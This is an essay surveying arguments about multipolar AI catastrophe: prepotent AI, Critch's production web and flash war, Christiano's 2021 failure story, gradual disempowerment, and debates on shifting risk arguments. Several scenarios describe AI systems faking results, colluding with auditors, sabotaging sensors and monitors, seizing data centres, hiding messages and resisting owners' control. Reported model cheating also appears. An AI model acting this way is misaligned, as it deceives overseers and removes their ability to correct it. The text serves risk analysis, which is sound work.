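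Most technical work on AI safety had dealt with the single/single case, in which one human directs one AI system. Critch and Krueger agreed that this was a hard and useful problem, but thought that solving it would soon lead to a world of many humans and many systems, which nobody had prepared for. They called this expectation the *multiplicity thesis*. They expected that once one person can get a powerful system to do what he or she wants, outsiders will demand a share in controlling it, and its makers may disagree about how to use it. The makers can also earn money by selling copies, while other laboratories learn to build their own.

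Critch and Krueger gave evidence both for and against the idea that people would manage anyway. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing trading programs caused a sudden crash in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, and generals entered the First World War with machine guns but used tactics from an earlier age. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which precedent AI would follow. They argued that researchers should work on the multi/multi case before the world becomes unstable enough to need the results.

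### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger wanted a term for AI that humanity could not stop, without assuming that it would be a superintelligence or even an agent. They called an AI system or technology *prepotent* if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that is at least as impactful as humanity and unstoppable to humanity. A transformation is as impactful as humanity if its effects are at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It is unstoppable if no group of humans existing at the time could stop or reverse it, even if every member agreed that they should, and changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

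An "AI system" here is any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, which need not cooperate or have the same maker. Prepotence therefore differs from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in several ways.

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what has it | One actor, such as a project, a state or an AI system | Any collection of automated units, including rival ones |
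| Over whom | Everyone else, including other AI systems | Humans |
| How much power | Enough for complete world domination | Enough to change the Earth as much as humanity has |
| Whether it needs a plan | Domination is something an agent would set out to do | No plan or common goal is necessary |
| Whether people could stop it | Not if the holder uses its advantage | Not even if they all agreed |

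Neither property implies the other. A government that uses an obedient AI to disable every other country's missiles has a DSA, but the AI is not prepotent, because the government can still tell it to stop. A group of machines could be prepotent even if none of them could defeat the rest. Critch and Krueger imagined automated corporations that spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, drilling and forestry until they can keep an economy going without people. Humans would then have nothing to offer in trade and no way to switch the economy off, and no single group would have been responsible for creating it. A lone superintelligence like the one Bostrom described would also be prepotent, so the definition covers a single dominant system as well as a group in which none dominates.

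Critch and Krueger used a virus as an example of something that can kill without a plan. It can kill a much larger animal just by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. They listed fast replication among the abilities that might make AI prepotent, along with scientific research beyond what all the best human experts could do together and skill at manipulating whole nations.

ARCHES calls prepotent AI *misaligned* if humanity could not survive it. It argues that prepotent AI would probably be misaligned unless people made a great effort to prevent this, since humans need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, and machines do not. An arbitrary prepotent system would probably leave the Earth as uninhabitable as an arbitrary planet. The comparison fits somewhat less well for a machine economy that grows out of the human one, because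 it would start from conditions in which people can live. But it would have no particular reason to preserve those conditions once it no longer needed people.

The second condition, that even unanimous humans could not stop the change, is what Shulman had wanted Christiano to say openly about his failure story. It also excludes some disasters caused by poor coordination. For example, the obedient farm managers that drain the aquifers are not prepotent, because their owners could still agree to stop them. Critch and Krueger recognised that humanity might die out despite being able to prevent it at every stage, and thought this might be very important, but they did not focus on it. In their main scenarios, failures of coordination lead to machines that nobody can stop. Together, those machines have much the same power over humans that Bostrom's winner would have had over everyone.

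### Whether loyal systems would coordinate for their owners

If every owner had a capable and perfectly loyal AI, the AIs could presumably do a lot of the coordinating by running the simulations that make war unnecessary, drafting treaties, and warning their owners about traps like the double embargo. Solving the single/single case might then be enough.

ARCHES addresses a slightly different objection, from optimists who expect people to coordinate by ordinary political means, but one of its thought experiments is relevant here. Critch and Krueger asked readers to imagine that ten years from now half of all people can think a thousand times faster than they do today. Diplomacy and science might advance enormously. But pollution might also grow enormously if the industries that sped up most were dirty ones, and many people might see a chance to seize power while everything was changing. Giving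 everybody a brilliant assistant could have similarly mixed effects, since the assistants would help people compete as well as agree.

Clifton gave more specific reasons not to expect peaceful bargaining by default. Human owners may dictate how their systems bargain, and people do not reliably bargain well. Systems that learned in competition with others may pick up human-like habits, such as refusing an unfair offer even when accepting it would leave them better off. Even fully rational systems may fail to settle on the same agreement when several good ones are available. Some forms of agreement also require systems that can inspect one another, and engineers may not have built in that ability. Dafoe and his co-authors also worried that society would settle into bad conventions early and find them hard to change.

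These are good reasons to think that loyalty does not guarantee coordination, but they do not show that coordination would usually fail. The fishing dispute depends on systems that can commit themselves before they talk. An owner who understood the game could forbid such commitments, although a country whose negotiator never makes threats invites threats from others. The objection is most convincing when everyone could lose a great deal and there is time to negotiate. Critch and Christiano argued about it directly in 2021.

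### Testing groups of agents

The 2020 paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's summary of it, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. In February 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field whose 44 authors include Clifton and three of the 2020 paper's authors. The survey divides failures into three kinds by what the agents want and what people want from them. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal, like two cars that swerve to avoid a collision and choose the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

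The survey repeats the central claim of the earlier agendas, that aligning each agent with its own user will not prevent conflict if the users want different things. It also describes how small faults can build up. If a message passes through twenty agents and each has a 98% chance of relaying it correctly, it arrives intact only about two thirds of the time. Hammond and his co-authors reported that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, but that developers still tested their systems in isolation. Such groups were fairly rare then, but customers now routinely use large teams of agents, so it matters more that developers test how agents behave together.

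Some experiments have started to fill this gap. The survey includes studies of driving agents that fail to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, of falsehoods and bias that spread through networks of models, and of agents that attack their AI overseers without any prompting. *Colosseum* (2026) is a more recent attempt to audit teams of cooperating agents for collusion. Researchers have also studied whether agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. This work is directly relevant to Drexler's proposal to have AI systems watch one another.

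Agents that collude or attack their overseers are working against the people they serve, so this behavior is evidence about alignment as much as about coordination. Testing what Clifton, Critch and Krueger feared most would require giving each agent a different owner, confirming that every agent followed its owner's wishes, and checking whether the owners ended up worse off than if they had all agreed to hold back.

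## 2021: Failure stories without a winner

In March 2021, Critch followed his research agenda with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories about how humanity might die out in a world of many AI systems and many owners. In these stories, no single person, company or machine causes the extinction. He wanted readers to think less about how fast AI improves and more about pressures that persist whoever is in charge.

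### The production web

The main story begins with rival technology companies selling software that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

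The most automated firms negotiate faster than people can, and they start to trade with one another. Together they cover materials, property, construction and utilities, and some run factories whose robots can build almost anything. This network, which Critch called the *production web*, eventually needs nothing from outside firms. One member also automates engineering, and within a few years software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

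At first people live very well, because the firms sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. But banks run by humans are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators with no useful records. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Lawsuits fail too, because courts applying competition law mostly consider whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting more goods for less money. By the time everybody agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have any reason to please anyone. They use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer survive.

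The blogger Scott Alexander had described an earlier version of the idea in 2016, an "ascended economy" of companies that operate without humans and gradually disregard human values. Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac" had described something similar in 1955.

### A process that anyone can carry out

Critch retold the story with different details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

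He called such a process a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP), meaning it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else.

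In the production web, the process is competition to produce more. Critch gave no growth rates, but invented figures can illustrate the pressure. Suppose automated firms start with 1% of all output, and their output grows 30% a year relative to everyone else's. Their share reaches about 12% after ten years, half after about 17.5 years and 90% after about 26. If their output grows 100% a year relative to the rest, their share passes half in under seven years.

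If governments closed half of the automated firms at the start, the 30% growth advantage would limit the delay in reaching the halfway point to less than three years, because the remaining firms would soon replace the lost output. Cutting the growth advantage to 15% instead would delay it by more than fifteen years. This is why Critch wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safer. He did not think all such processes were harmful, and supported, for example, the idea of a market in which companies compete to find better ways of regulating AI.

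One reader objected to Critch's assumption that firms always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may oppose automation. Either would reduce the growth advantage of automation, perhaps by enough to give people decades more to respond.

### Wars and economies that move too fast

Critch also wrote versions in which the catastrophe happens quickly. In his "flash war", two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation if the other attacks. Then a system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one variant the machines retaliate automatically, in the other human officers retaliate because those are their orders, and in both everyone dies. More reliable software would make the accident less likely, but Critch thought the practice of deterring threats with threats was also an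 essential cause.

His "flash economy" takes less than two years to become unstoppable. A company releases free software for automated organisations that arrange business deals and take a share of the profits in a digital currency. After two months there are dozens of these organisations, and after five months they have deals with almost every major company. Some run anonymous news sites that shape public opinion. One particularly rich organisation builds free homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the year. Almost everyone is delighted, so governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

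In the second year, three of the organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own sector against the other two.

### Whether loyal firms would let their owners starve

Christiano, commenting on the post, asked why the firms would ruin their own shareholders. Even if a firm's AI did what its owners wanted, he argued, competition would force the firm to automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. But the owners could still decide how to spend the proceeds. The AI would warn the board long before food and oxygen ran short, and if they did, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He concluded that the story required an ordinary alignment failure inside the firms.

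Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that it is dangerous to treat a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. If a system has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million in a row right is practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of competition law.

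Christiano considered such a system plainly misaligned. In his view, an AI that takes its owners' property and does not return it when asked, or that behaves well only when they can check, has exactly the fault that alignment research is supposed to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining different kinds of meeting. If a small team could do the check in a couple of days, a system that skipped it would at first be only slightly misaligned. If the check took a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, Christiano's description would fit better.

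They also disagreed about how much an organisation would lose by caring about people. Critch feared that organisations that aimed only to acquire resources would outcompete those that spent some on human ends. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of the world would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third.) He added that taxes typically transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers.

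Critch answered that the danger might come from a business culture that values only power and growth. If this culture made one country more productive, a rival country would have to copy it, and the two growth-minded cultures might cooperate better than the countries did. Christiano asked for an example. He did not see why competition would favour such cooperation, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese manufacturers would lose out to one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit, but loyal firms could make the same bargain.

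Shulman expected governments to intervene, since the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and loyal AI advisers would tell leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. These powers are also few enough to bargain with one another. Shulman allowed that they might still knowingly take enormous risks, or that AI might let small firms and countries catch up before the leading powers could prevent it. Kosoy added that people with loyal AI systems could ask them to design systems that cooperate better. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would give up control step by step until humanity died out this century, compared with at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

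Christiano has the stronger argument about the original story. The shareholders die too, and a firm that cared about them at all would try to prevent that. Critch's account of the boards explains why owners would loosen their control, but not why a loyal machine would refuse to give it back. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that the story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either one.

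But Christiano's argument applies only to people whom some AI serves. A firm loyal to its shareholders has no duty to a person who owns no shares and whose work it does not need. Critch quoted an example from Katja Grace in which a man called Bob gets what he wants, a thriving business now, by letting an AI with strange values take the distant future, which harms the rest of the world.

### Machines that make everything look good

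Christiano published his own failure story in April 2021, some months after writing it, when Critch's post reminded him to release it. It resembles Part I of his 2019 account, in which machines become very good at reaching goals that people can measure, but it is more detailed. He called it a story of "outer" alignment failure because the machines do pursue the kind of goal that their training rewards. That goal is to produce results that people will approve of in hindsight, but approval is only a stand-in for what people want.

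In this story, AI runs factories, warehouses and building sites, designs weapons and helps to develop better AI. Investors fear missing out, and the American defence establishment fears falling behind China. At first people understand what is happening, but factory designs and investment plans become too complicated to follow. People then start to judge the systems only by results, such as whether their account balances grow and whether American cities survive simulated wars.

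Some early failures are easy to recognise. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent but fictitious earnings. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the enemy take it, as long as the enemy also corrupts the city's communications so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for frauds that come to light months later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras and other sensors that deceiving all of them is very hard. These measures work. When criminals can steal and kidnap using drones that nobody can trace to an owner, new rules and more surveillance make every attack traceable.

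But AI systems increasingly build and maintain these safeguards, which people understand less and less. People train some AI watchdogs to look for danger, and these always report something frightening that they cannot demonstrate in a way people understand. People ask other watchdogs for reassurance and always get it. Eventually nobody can tell a real warning from a false one. A country could still shut the machines down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless its rivals did the same. Most people are also healthier, richer and happier than before.

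The safeguards finally fail, and no report shows it. Machines put security flaws into some sensors, destroy other sensors too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize the data centres, where they replace the training data with images of perfect news. They stop or kill people who try to interfere. The machines have achieved all their goals, and humans are dead or powerless.

One reader asked why no security AI would earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that people would already have trained systems to explain such risks to them, so the plot could succeed only if its steps did not look clearly bad even after somebody pointed out the catch. He admitted this was one of the more pessimistic parts of the story. Dai thought something else would probably go wrong first, such as AI-powered propaganda that drove people collectively insane. He also asked why researchers would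 not use AI to improve alignment. Christiano said they would, but in the story it was not enough. He expected people in reality to have more time and make much more progress than those in the story, but also to be less competent and less united.

### Who has won at the end

Critch and Christiano described similar economies but disagreed about what goes wrong in them.

| | Critch's production web | Christiano's 2021 story |
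|---|---|---|
| Cause | Competition makes owners give up control, and the firms' aims drift away from human interests | Each machine tries to make results look good |
| Warning signs | Regulators lose track of the firms, and boards become uneasy | Frauds and false reports, which people correct until no more appear |
| Chance to stop | Until the factories can defend themselves, if governments act together | Until people can no longer recognise real danger, if rival powers act together |
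| Who has power at the end | The automated firms jointly | AI systems jointly, though they compete with one another |

A treaty that slowed competition might prevent Critch's catastrophe, but it would only postpone Christiano's unless people used the time to find a better way of training AI. One commenter saw Christiano's story as a counterexample to the hope that good institutions and constant vigilance could keep imperfect AI under control, because people in the story try this and it works only for a while.

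The stories differ on whether anybody wins. Nobody wins the flash war, because it leaves no survivors. In the production web, no firm plans to rule the world and none can command the others, so none has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in Bostrom's sense. But people cannot stop the firms even after everyone agrees that the firms should be stopped, which makes the production web prepotent. Humanity has lost to the machines as a group. This is especially clear in the flash economy when three organisations agree on how to divide the Earth. Christiano's machines also keep competing, much as the marketing systems of two burger chains would, but many of them benefit from an outcome in which humans are deceived.

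The point of no return is harder to identify. In Critch's version with the automated banks, governments find that they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them, so they do nothing. If they could have won that war, humanity could still physically save itself then, but politics might prevent it. The loss becomes certain only later, when the factories are too well defended. The point of no return may therefore come before the machines have any military advantage over people, as in Kokotajlo's examples. Critch's stories differ from Bostrom's mainly in how that advantage arises, because no agent has to seek it and no single agent could give it up for the others.

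### A world that no longer needs people

Critch's stories end in extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses similar pressures to explain how people might permanently lose their influence, whether or not they survive. Krueger, who wrote the 2020 agenda with Critch, was one of its co-authors.

They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people can deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. More importantly, none of them could function without people. A customer can buy coffee because somebody needs her work and pays her for it. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to produce what she wants.

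Governments likewise depend on citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily neglect them. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and a government that becomes too oppressive risks a revolt. A government with automated police might detect a planned revolt and prevent it. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers usually disappears when their communities fail, but this limit would no longer apply if AI systems could sustain and spread the ideology.

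Trying to repair one of these losses may worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies to pay an income to everyone who has lost a job, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also use their money to influence elections and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubted that people would notice the problem and correct it, or that the state, the market and culture would keep one another in check.

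They distinguished two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer but lose influence. For example, if human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of the world's income would fall from 100% to 2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

This can happen without any AI betraying anyone or seeking power, and Kulveit and his co-authors thought that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. This account improves on the production web because no firm has to ruin its own shareholders, since a company can make everyone else unnecessary while serving its owners faithfully.

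However, the owners might then keep control, leaving a small group of people in power. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged that most of the debate concerns this possibility. They replied that AI would work too fast, and on too large and complicated a scale, for humans to oversee it. They also cited an argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly, since English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting in a strong position. But unlike the landowners, owners with loyal AI would have advisers who understood the new economy better than their rivals did and wanted only to help their employers. If the AI could not explain its decisions to the owners or would not accept correction, it would be misaligned by Christiano's standard. The argument therefore explains how most people could lose their influence better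 than it explains how everybody could.

Kulveit and his co-authors proposed measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They thought limits on AI would mostly buy time, because companies would have a strong incentive to evade them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They said nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also quoted Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand the Earth over to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

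### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher then at the University of Edinburgh, described a different kind of gradual catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasted *decisive* risks, which come from abrupt, large-scale events, with *accumulative* ones. In the accumulative case, many less severe disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. "Decisive" here describes the event and does not imply that anyone has a decisive strategic advantage.

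Her example is set in 2040. AI has made propaganda so convincing that people no longer agree on basic facts. Criminals can break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

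This story can end with nobody holding any advantage, and in that respect it resembles the flash war more than the production web. The difference matters because people sometimes group all gradual accounts together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in nearly Kasirzadeh's terms, as accumulated damage that ends in a critical event, but illustrates it with people who lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. Stronger power grids and emergency services would help against a sudden collapse but would do little for people in a prosperous economy that no longer needs them.

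Kasirzadeh considered the obvious objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replied that the modern world is far more closely connected, and pointed to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not that its effects would be permanent, and economies recovered from it within years. To show that a collapse would be permanent, one would need to identify something survivors could not rebuild, or someone who would stop them from rebuilding.

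Kasirzadeh also answered the objection that nobody could predict the combined effect of so many small harms. She thought the complexity made her account more realistic, and called for simulations and monitoring to detect when society was approaching a dangerous threshold. She conceded that researchers do not yet know which early warning signs to look for. Even without reliable forecasts, researchers can use the hypothesis to find possible gaps in other analyses. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh used it to criticise a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, arguing that they would have to complicate the model to include a wider range of causes.

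### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected more broadly to both accounts. He welcomed their attention to politics, economics and culture, but thought they still treated technology as the force that drives history while society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, and Jedlička wanted them to include feedback that slows it, such as public anger that leads to new laws. In the earlier illustration with invented growth rates, such feedback might shrink the automated firms' 30% advantage as people noticed what was happening.

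People may also react to what they expect before it happens. Jedlička compared this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He used the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people's expectation of very powerful AI could cause even if the technology had not arrived.

His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who devote much of their argument to why resistance might fail. Governments and companies that refuse to automate may lose to those that automate, and automated police could break up protests. But Kulveit and colleagues say much less about resistance that begins early and succeeds. Jedlička shows that the future is harder to predict than a steady decline would suggest, but he doesn't show that it will be better. Public conflict might produce an international agreement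 to slow down, or it might frighten governments into automating their armies sooner.

Much depends on when people resist, because a general strike can force a government to negotiate while it still needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines do all of that work, the same strike would barely harm the government.

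## 2018 to 2021: How researchers at the time described and measured the change

By 2021, people who feared an AI catastrophe had several quite different accounts of how it would happen, and this troubled some of them. From 2018 on, researchers who shared the fear argued about whether their reasons for it had changed because they were correcting mistakes or because they were defending a belief they did not want to give up. A few also tried to measure how far opinion had moved.

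### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic case

Ben Garfinkel described the standard disaster story in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a London conference for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them had begun to consider careers in AI safety. In the story, researchers give a simple goal to a single system that has suddenly become far more capable than any other.

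He was not convinced that anyone should expect such a jump. He also thought the story reversed the order of events, since machine learning developers usually supply the goal or the feedback before the system becomes capable. They can also train systems to do things that nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising a face or flying a helicopter, so he did not see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to teach.

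Garfinkel also complained that the published case consisted mainly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, most of it from before the rise of deep learning, and that hardly any sceptical expert had gone through it point by point. A reply to the talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, agreed that the field had no good critics, because the people best qualified to criticise it thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth their time. Garfinkel had met safety researchers who no longer relied on a single huge jump in AI capabilities, but many of the newer arguments existed only in private conversations or in people's heads. He still favoured work on AI because fewer than a hundred people were studying its long-term risks and he knew of no decisive argument for any other cause either.

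Garfinkel suggested watching for what he called *justification drift*, in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change. He thought members of such a community should suspect motivated reasoning, and he offered himself as a possible example. Concern about accidents with superhuman AI had first drawn him to the subject, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to the danger that AI would destabilise relations between states.

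Two years later, Garfinkel explained in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He then answered readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at 0.1% to 1%, roughly a tenth of what he had once believed.

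Garfinkel expected gradual progress to give developers many chances to notice a fault. Someone who trained a cleaning robot only to minimise dust, for example, would see it misbehave in simulation before it had learned to open a door, let alone take over the world. One reader objected that a system might look aligned until it was powerful enough to win. Garfinkel replied that he expected some clumsy or harmless deceptions first, though he admitted that this depended on progress being fairly continuous. The cheating that METR and OpenAI later found in AI models is the kind of early sign he had in mind. But OpenAI had trouble correcting it, which shows that noticing a fault early does not guarantee that developers can fix it.

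Garfinkel did not think that having many AI systems would itself make people much safer. He wrote that if most of the systems were badly misaligned, people should not rely on them to balance one another, just as endangered gorillas should not rely on warring groups of humans to do so.

### Which parts of the argument changed

Garfinkel had noticed that the arguments for AI risk had shifted, and Adamczewski (2019) tried to specify how in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He identified three features of Bostrom's argument: a focus on alignment, the assumption of a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Newer arguments lacked one or more of these features.

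| Argument | Is misaligned AI the source of the danger? | Does it need a sudden jump? | How bad is the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Yes | Yes | An existential catastrophe is likely |
| Christiano's and Grace's gradual scenarios | Yes | No | Human values lose their influence, which may or may not count as existential |
| Misuse, war between great powers, values eroded by competition | No | No | Serious, but rarely existential |

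Adamczewski thought Bostrom's version depended heavily on the discontinuity. It explained why one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), why people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and why a treacherous turn was likely. Without a discontinuity, he argued, weaker systems should try to deceive people and fail, and people should be able to correct the fault while the systems are still harmless. The newer arguments had not explained in any detail why this would not happen.

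He somewhat overstated how much Bostrom's argument depended on a jump. Bostrom's one-year takeoff produces a single winner without one, and his treacherous turn doesn't require one either. But he was right that the replacements were thin. In early 2019 they consisted of a few blog posts and interviews, while the original had a whole book.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for other researchers, pointed out that whether one system can gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) depends on the gap between the most capable AI and the next most capable, while the gradual scenarios depend on the gap between AI systems and people. If the best system scores 100 on some scale of ability, the second best 99 and humans 10, no system is close to dominating the others, but people may still lose control of the future.

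Shah was also unsatisfied by the suggestion that people would fix misalignment early. They might notice the problem without knowing how to fix it, and a weak system can be useful enough to sell even if its goals are slightly wrong. He expected humanity to cope in the end, but mostly because he had a general faith that people deal with problems as they arise.

Researchers were still arguing about this after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A critic quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* complained that the book moves from current models straight to a very strong superintelligence, skipping the crucial period in which people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky answers that the discontinuity hardly matters, because the first real chance to take over comes only once, however smoothly AI reaches it.

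### Whether only one assumption had fallen

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, described the change as close to a replacement. In a podcast interview, he contrasted Bostrom's story with Christiano's and said that many of the most prominent people were no longer making Bostrom's arguments.

Sammy Martin replied in 2020, in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, that people had lost confidence in one assumption and kept the rest. He distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is merely very fast. On his reading, the old argument about self-improvement established that AI will improve extremely quickly once it can do everything people can. Christiano accepted this and disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about the years before human-level AI.

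Martin illustrated this by adding a curve to Bostrom's graph of a takeoff. Bostrom's line rises slowly until AI reaches human level, then bends sharply upwards. Martin's line starts bending earlier, because AI that is not yet as good as a human researcher can already speed up research a little. After human level, the two lines are about equally steep. Martin's line also reaches human level sooner, if building such an AI is equally difficult in both cases. Martin thought Christiano could even accept that a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AI would improve itself explosively, as Yudkowsky had said, but Christiano expected other AI to exist by then.

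This shows that the two accounts are compatible, which MacAskill's description makes easy to miss. It is weaker evidence that the old argument supports the new conclusions. An AI that arrives in a world without comparable AIs can defeat everyone, but the same AI probably cannot if many others are nearly as capable, so whether there is one winner depends on an assumption that Martin treated as a detail. Christiano's Part I example of a police department that learns to hide complaints also depends very little on an intelligence explosion. Both accounts do claim that a very capable system with the wrong goals is dangerous. AI Impacts later catalogued a general argument that AI systems with bad goals will become so competent that they end up controlling the future, and listed both Bostrom and Christiano among those who probably endorse it.

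### New reasons for an old belief

Suppose a man insists that his neighbour is a thief because he saw him carrying a television at night. When the television turns out to be the neighbour's own, the man points to the neighbour's expensive car instead. He may be right, but his friends will wonder whether anything would make him drop the accusation.

There were grounds for similar suspicion about AI. By 2018, interest in the subject had become part of the culture of effective altruism, as Garfinkel pointed out, and nobody would learn for a long time whether work on it had done any good. He later recalled a period when many people in the movement thought the danger was overwhelming, very near and likely to arrive suddenly, and considered every criticism weak. Confidence in a sudden jump then fell because of arguments that did not depend on new discoveries. Garfinkel saw no reason why somebody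 couldn't have written Christiano's influential 2018 essay in the mid-2000s, and Hanson and Grace had made good criticisms years earlier. So either people had believed the old case too readily or they were wrong to abandon it. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," Garfinkel wrote, but he wasn't sure what.

Another critic asked why new researchers had invented their own arguments instead of refining the old ones, if the old ones were sound.

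However, people often have several reasons to fear something before anybody understands it well. Richard Ngo, who had warned in 2019 that the growing number of arguments about AI risk might be a sign of motivated thinking, made this point with a comparison to nuclear weapons that he credited to a colleague. A movement against nuclear weapons in the 1930s would probably have included people with different fears. Some of those fears would look silly today, but the movement would still have been right to worry.

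Wei Dai objected that the new reasons were not as new as they seemed. He and others in the early discussions had wanted a singleton partly because they thought competition among many AI systems might end badly whatever anyone did. By his account, at least some people already feared a multipolar world then, and later writers gave that fear more attention. Dai also told Garfinkel that LessWrong readers had noticed many of the problems with the classic arguments before Garfinkel did.

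Ngo and Dai then discussed how much a change of argument should count. Ngo thought that people changing their minds, or newcomers rejecting the original case, was weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that some of this would happen in an important field too, so only an unusual amount should count. The effect could be small. If, to use made-up numbers, a field with a sound worry had a 60% chance of revising its arguments this much within a few years, and a field with an unsound worry had an 80% chance, then someone who was 50% confident that the worry was sound should lower their confidence to about 43%.

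The suspicion also assumes that the conclusion did not change, but in part it did. Garfinkel's own estimate fell about tenfold, and he thought that the whole community had become less gloomy and had started to worry about a wider range of dangers, as people do when they respond to criticism. They still gave the same priority to working on AI, which he defended on the separate ground that so few people were doing it. His criticism therefore seems strongest against the confidence that people had in the years just after *Superintelligence*. The newer accounts have to be examined directly, since the motives behind them are very little evidence of whether they are right.

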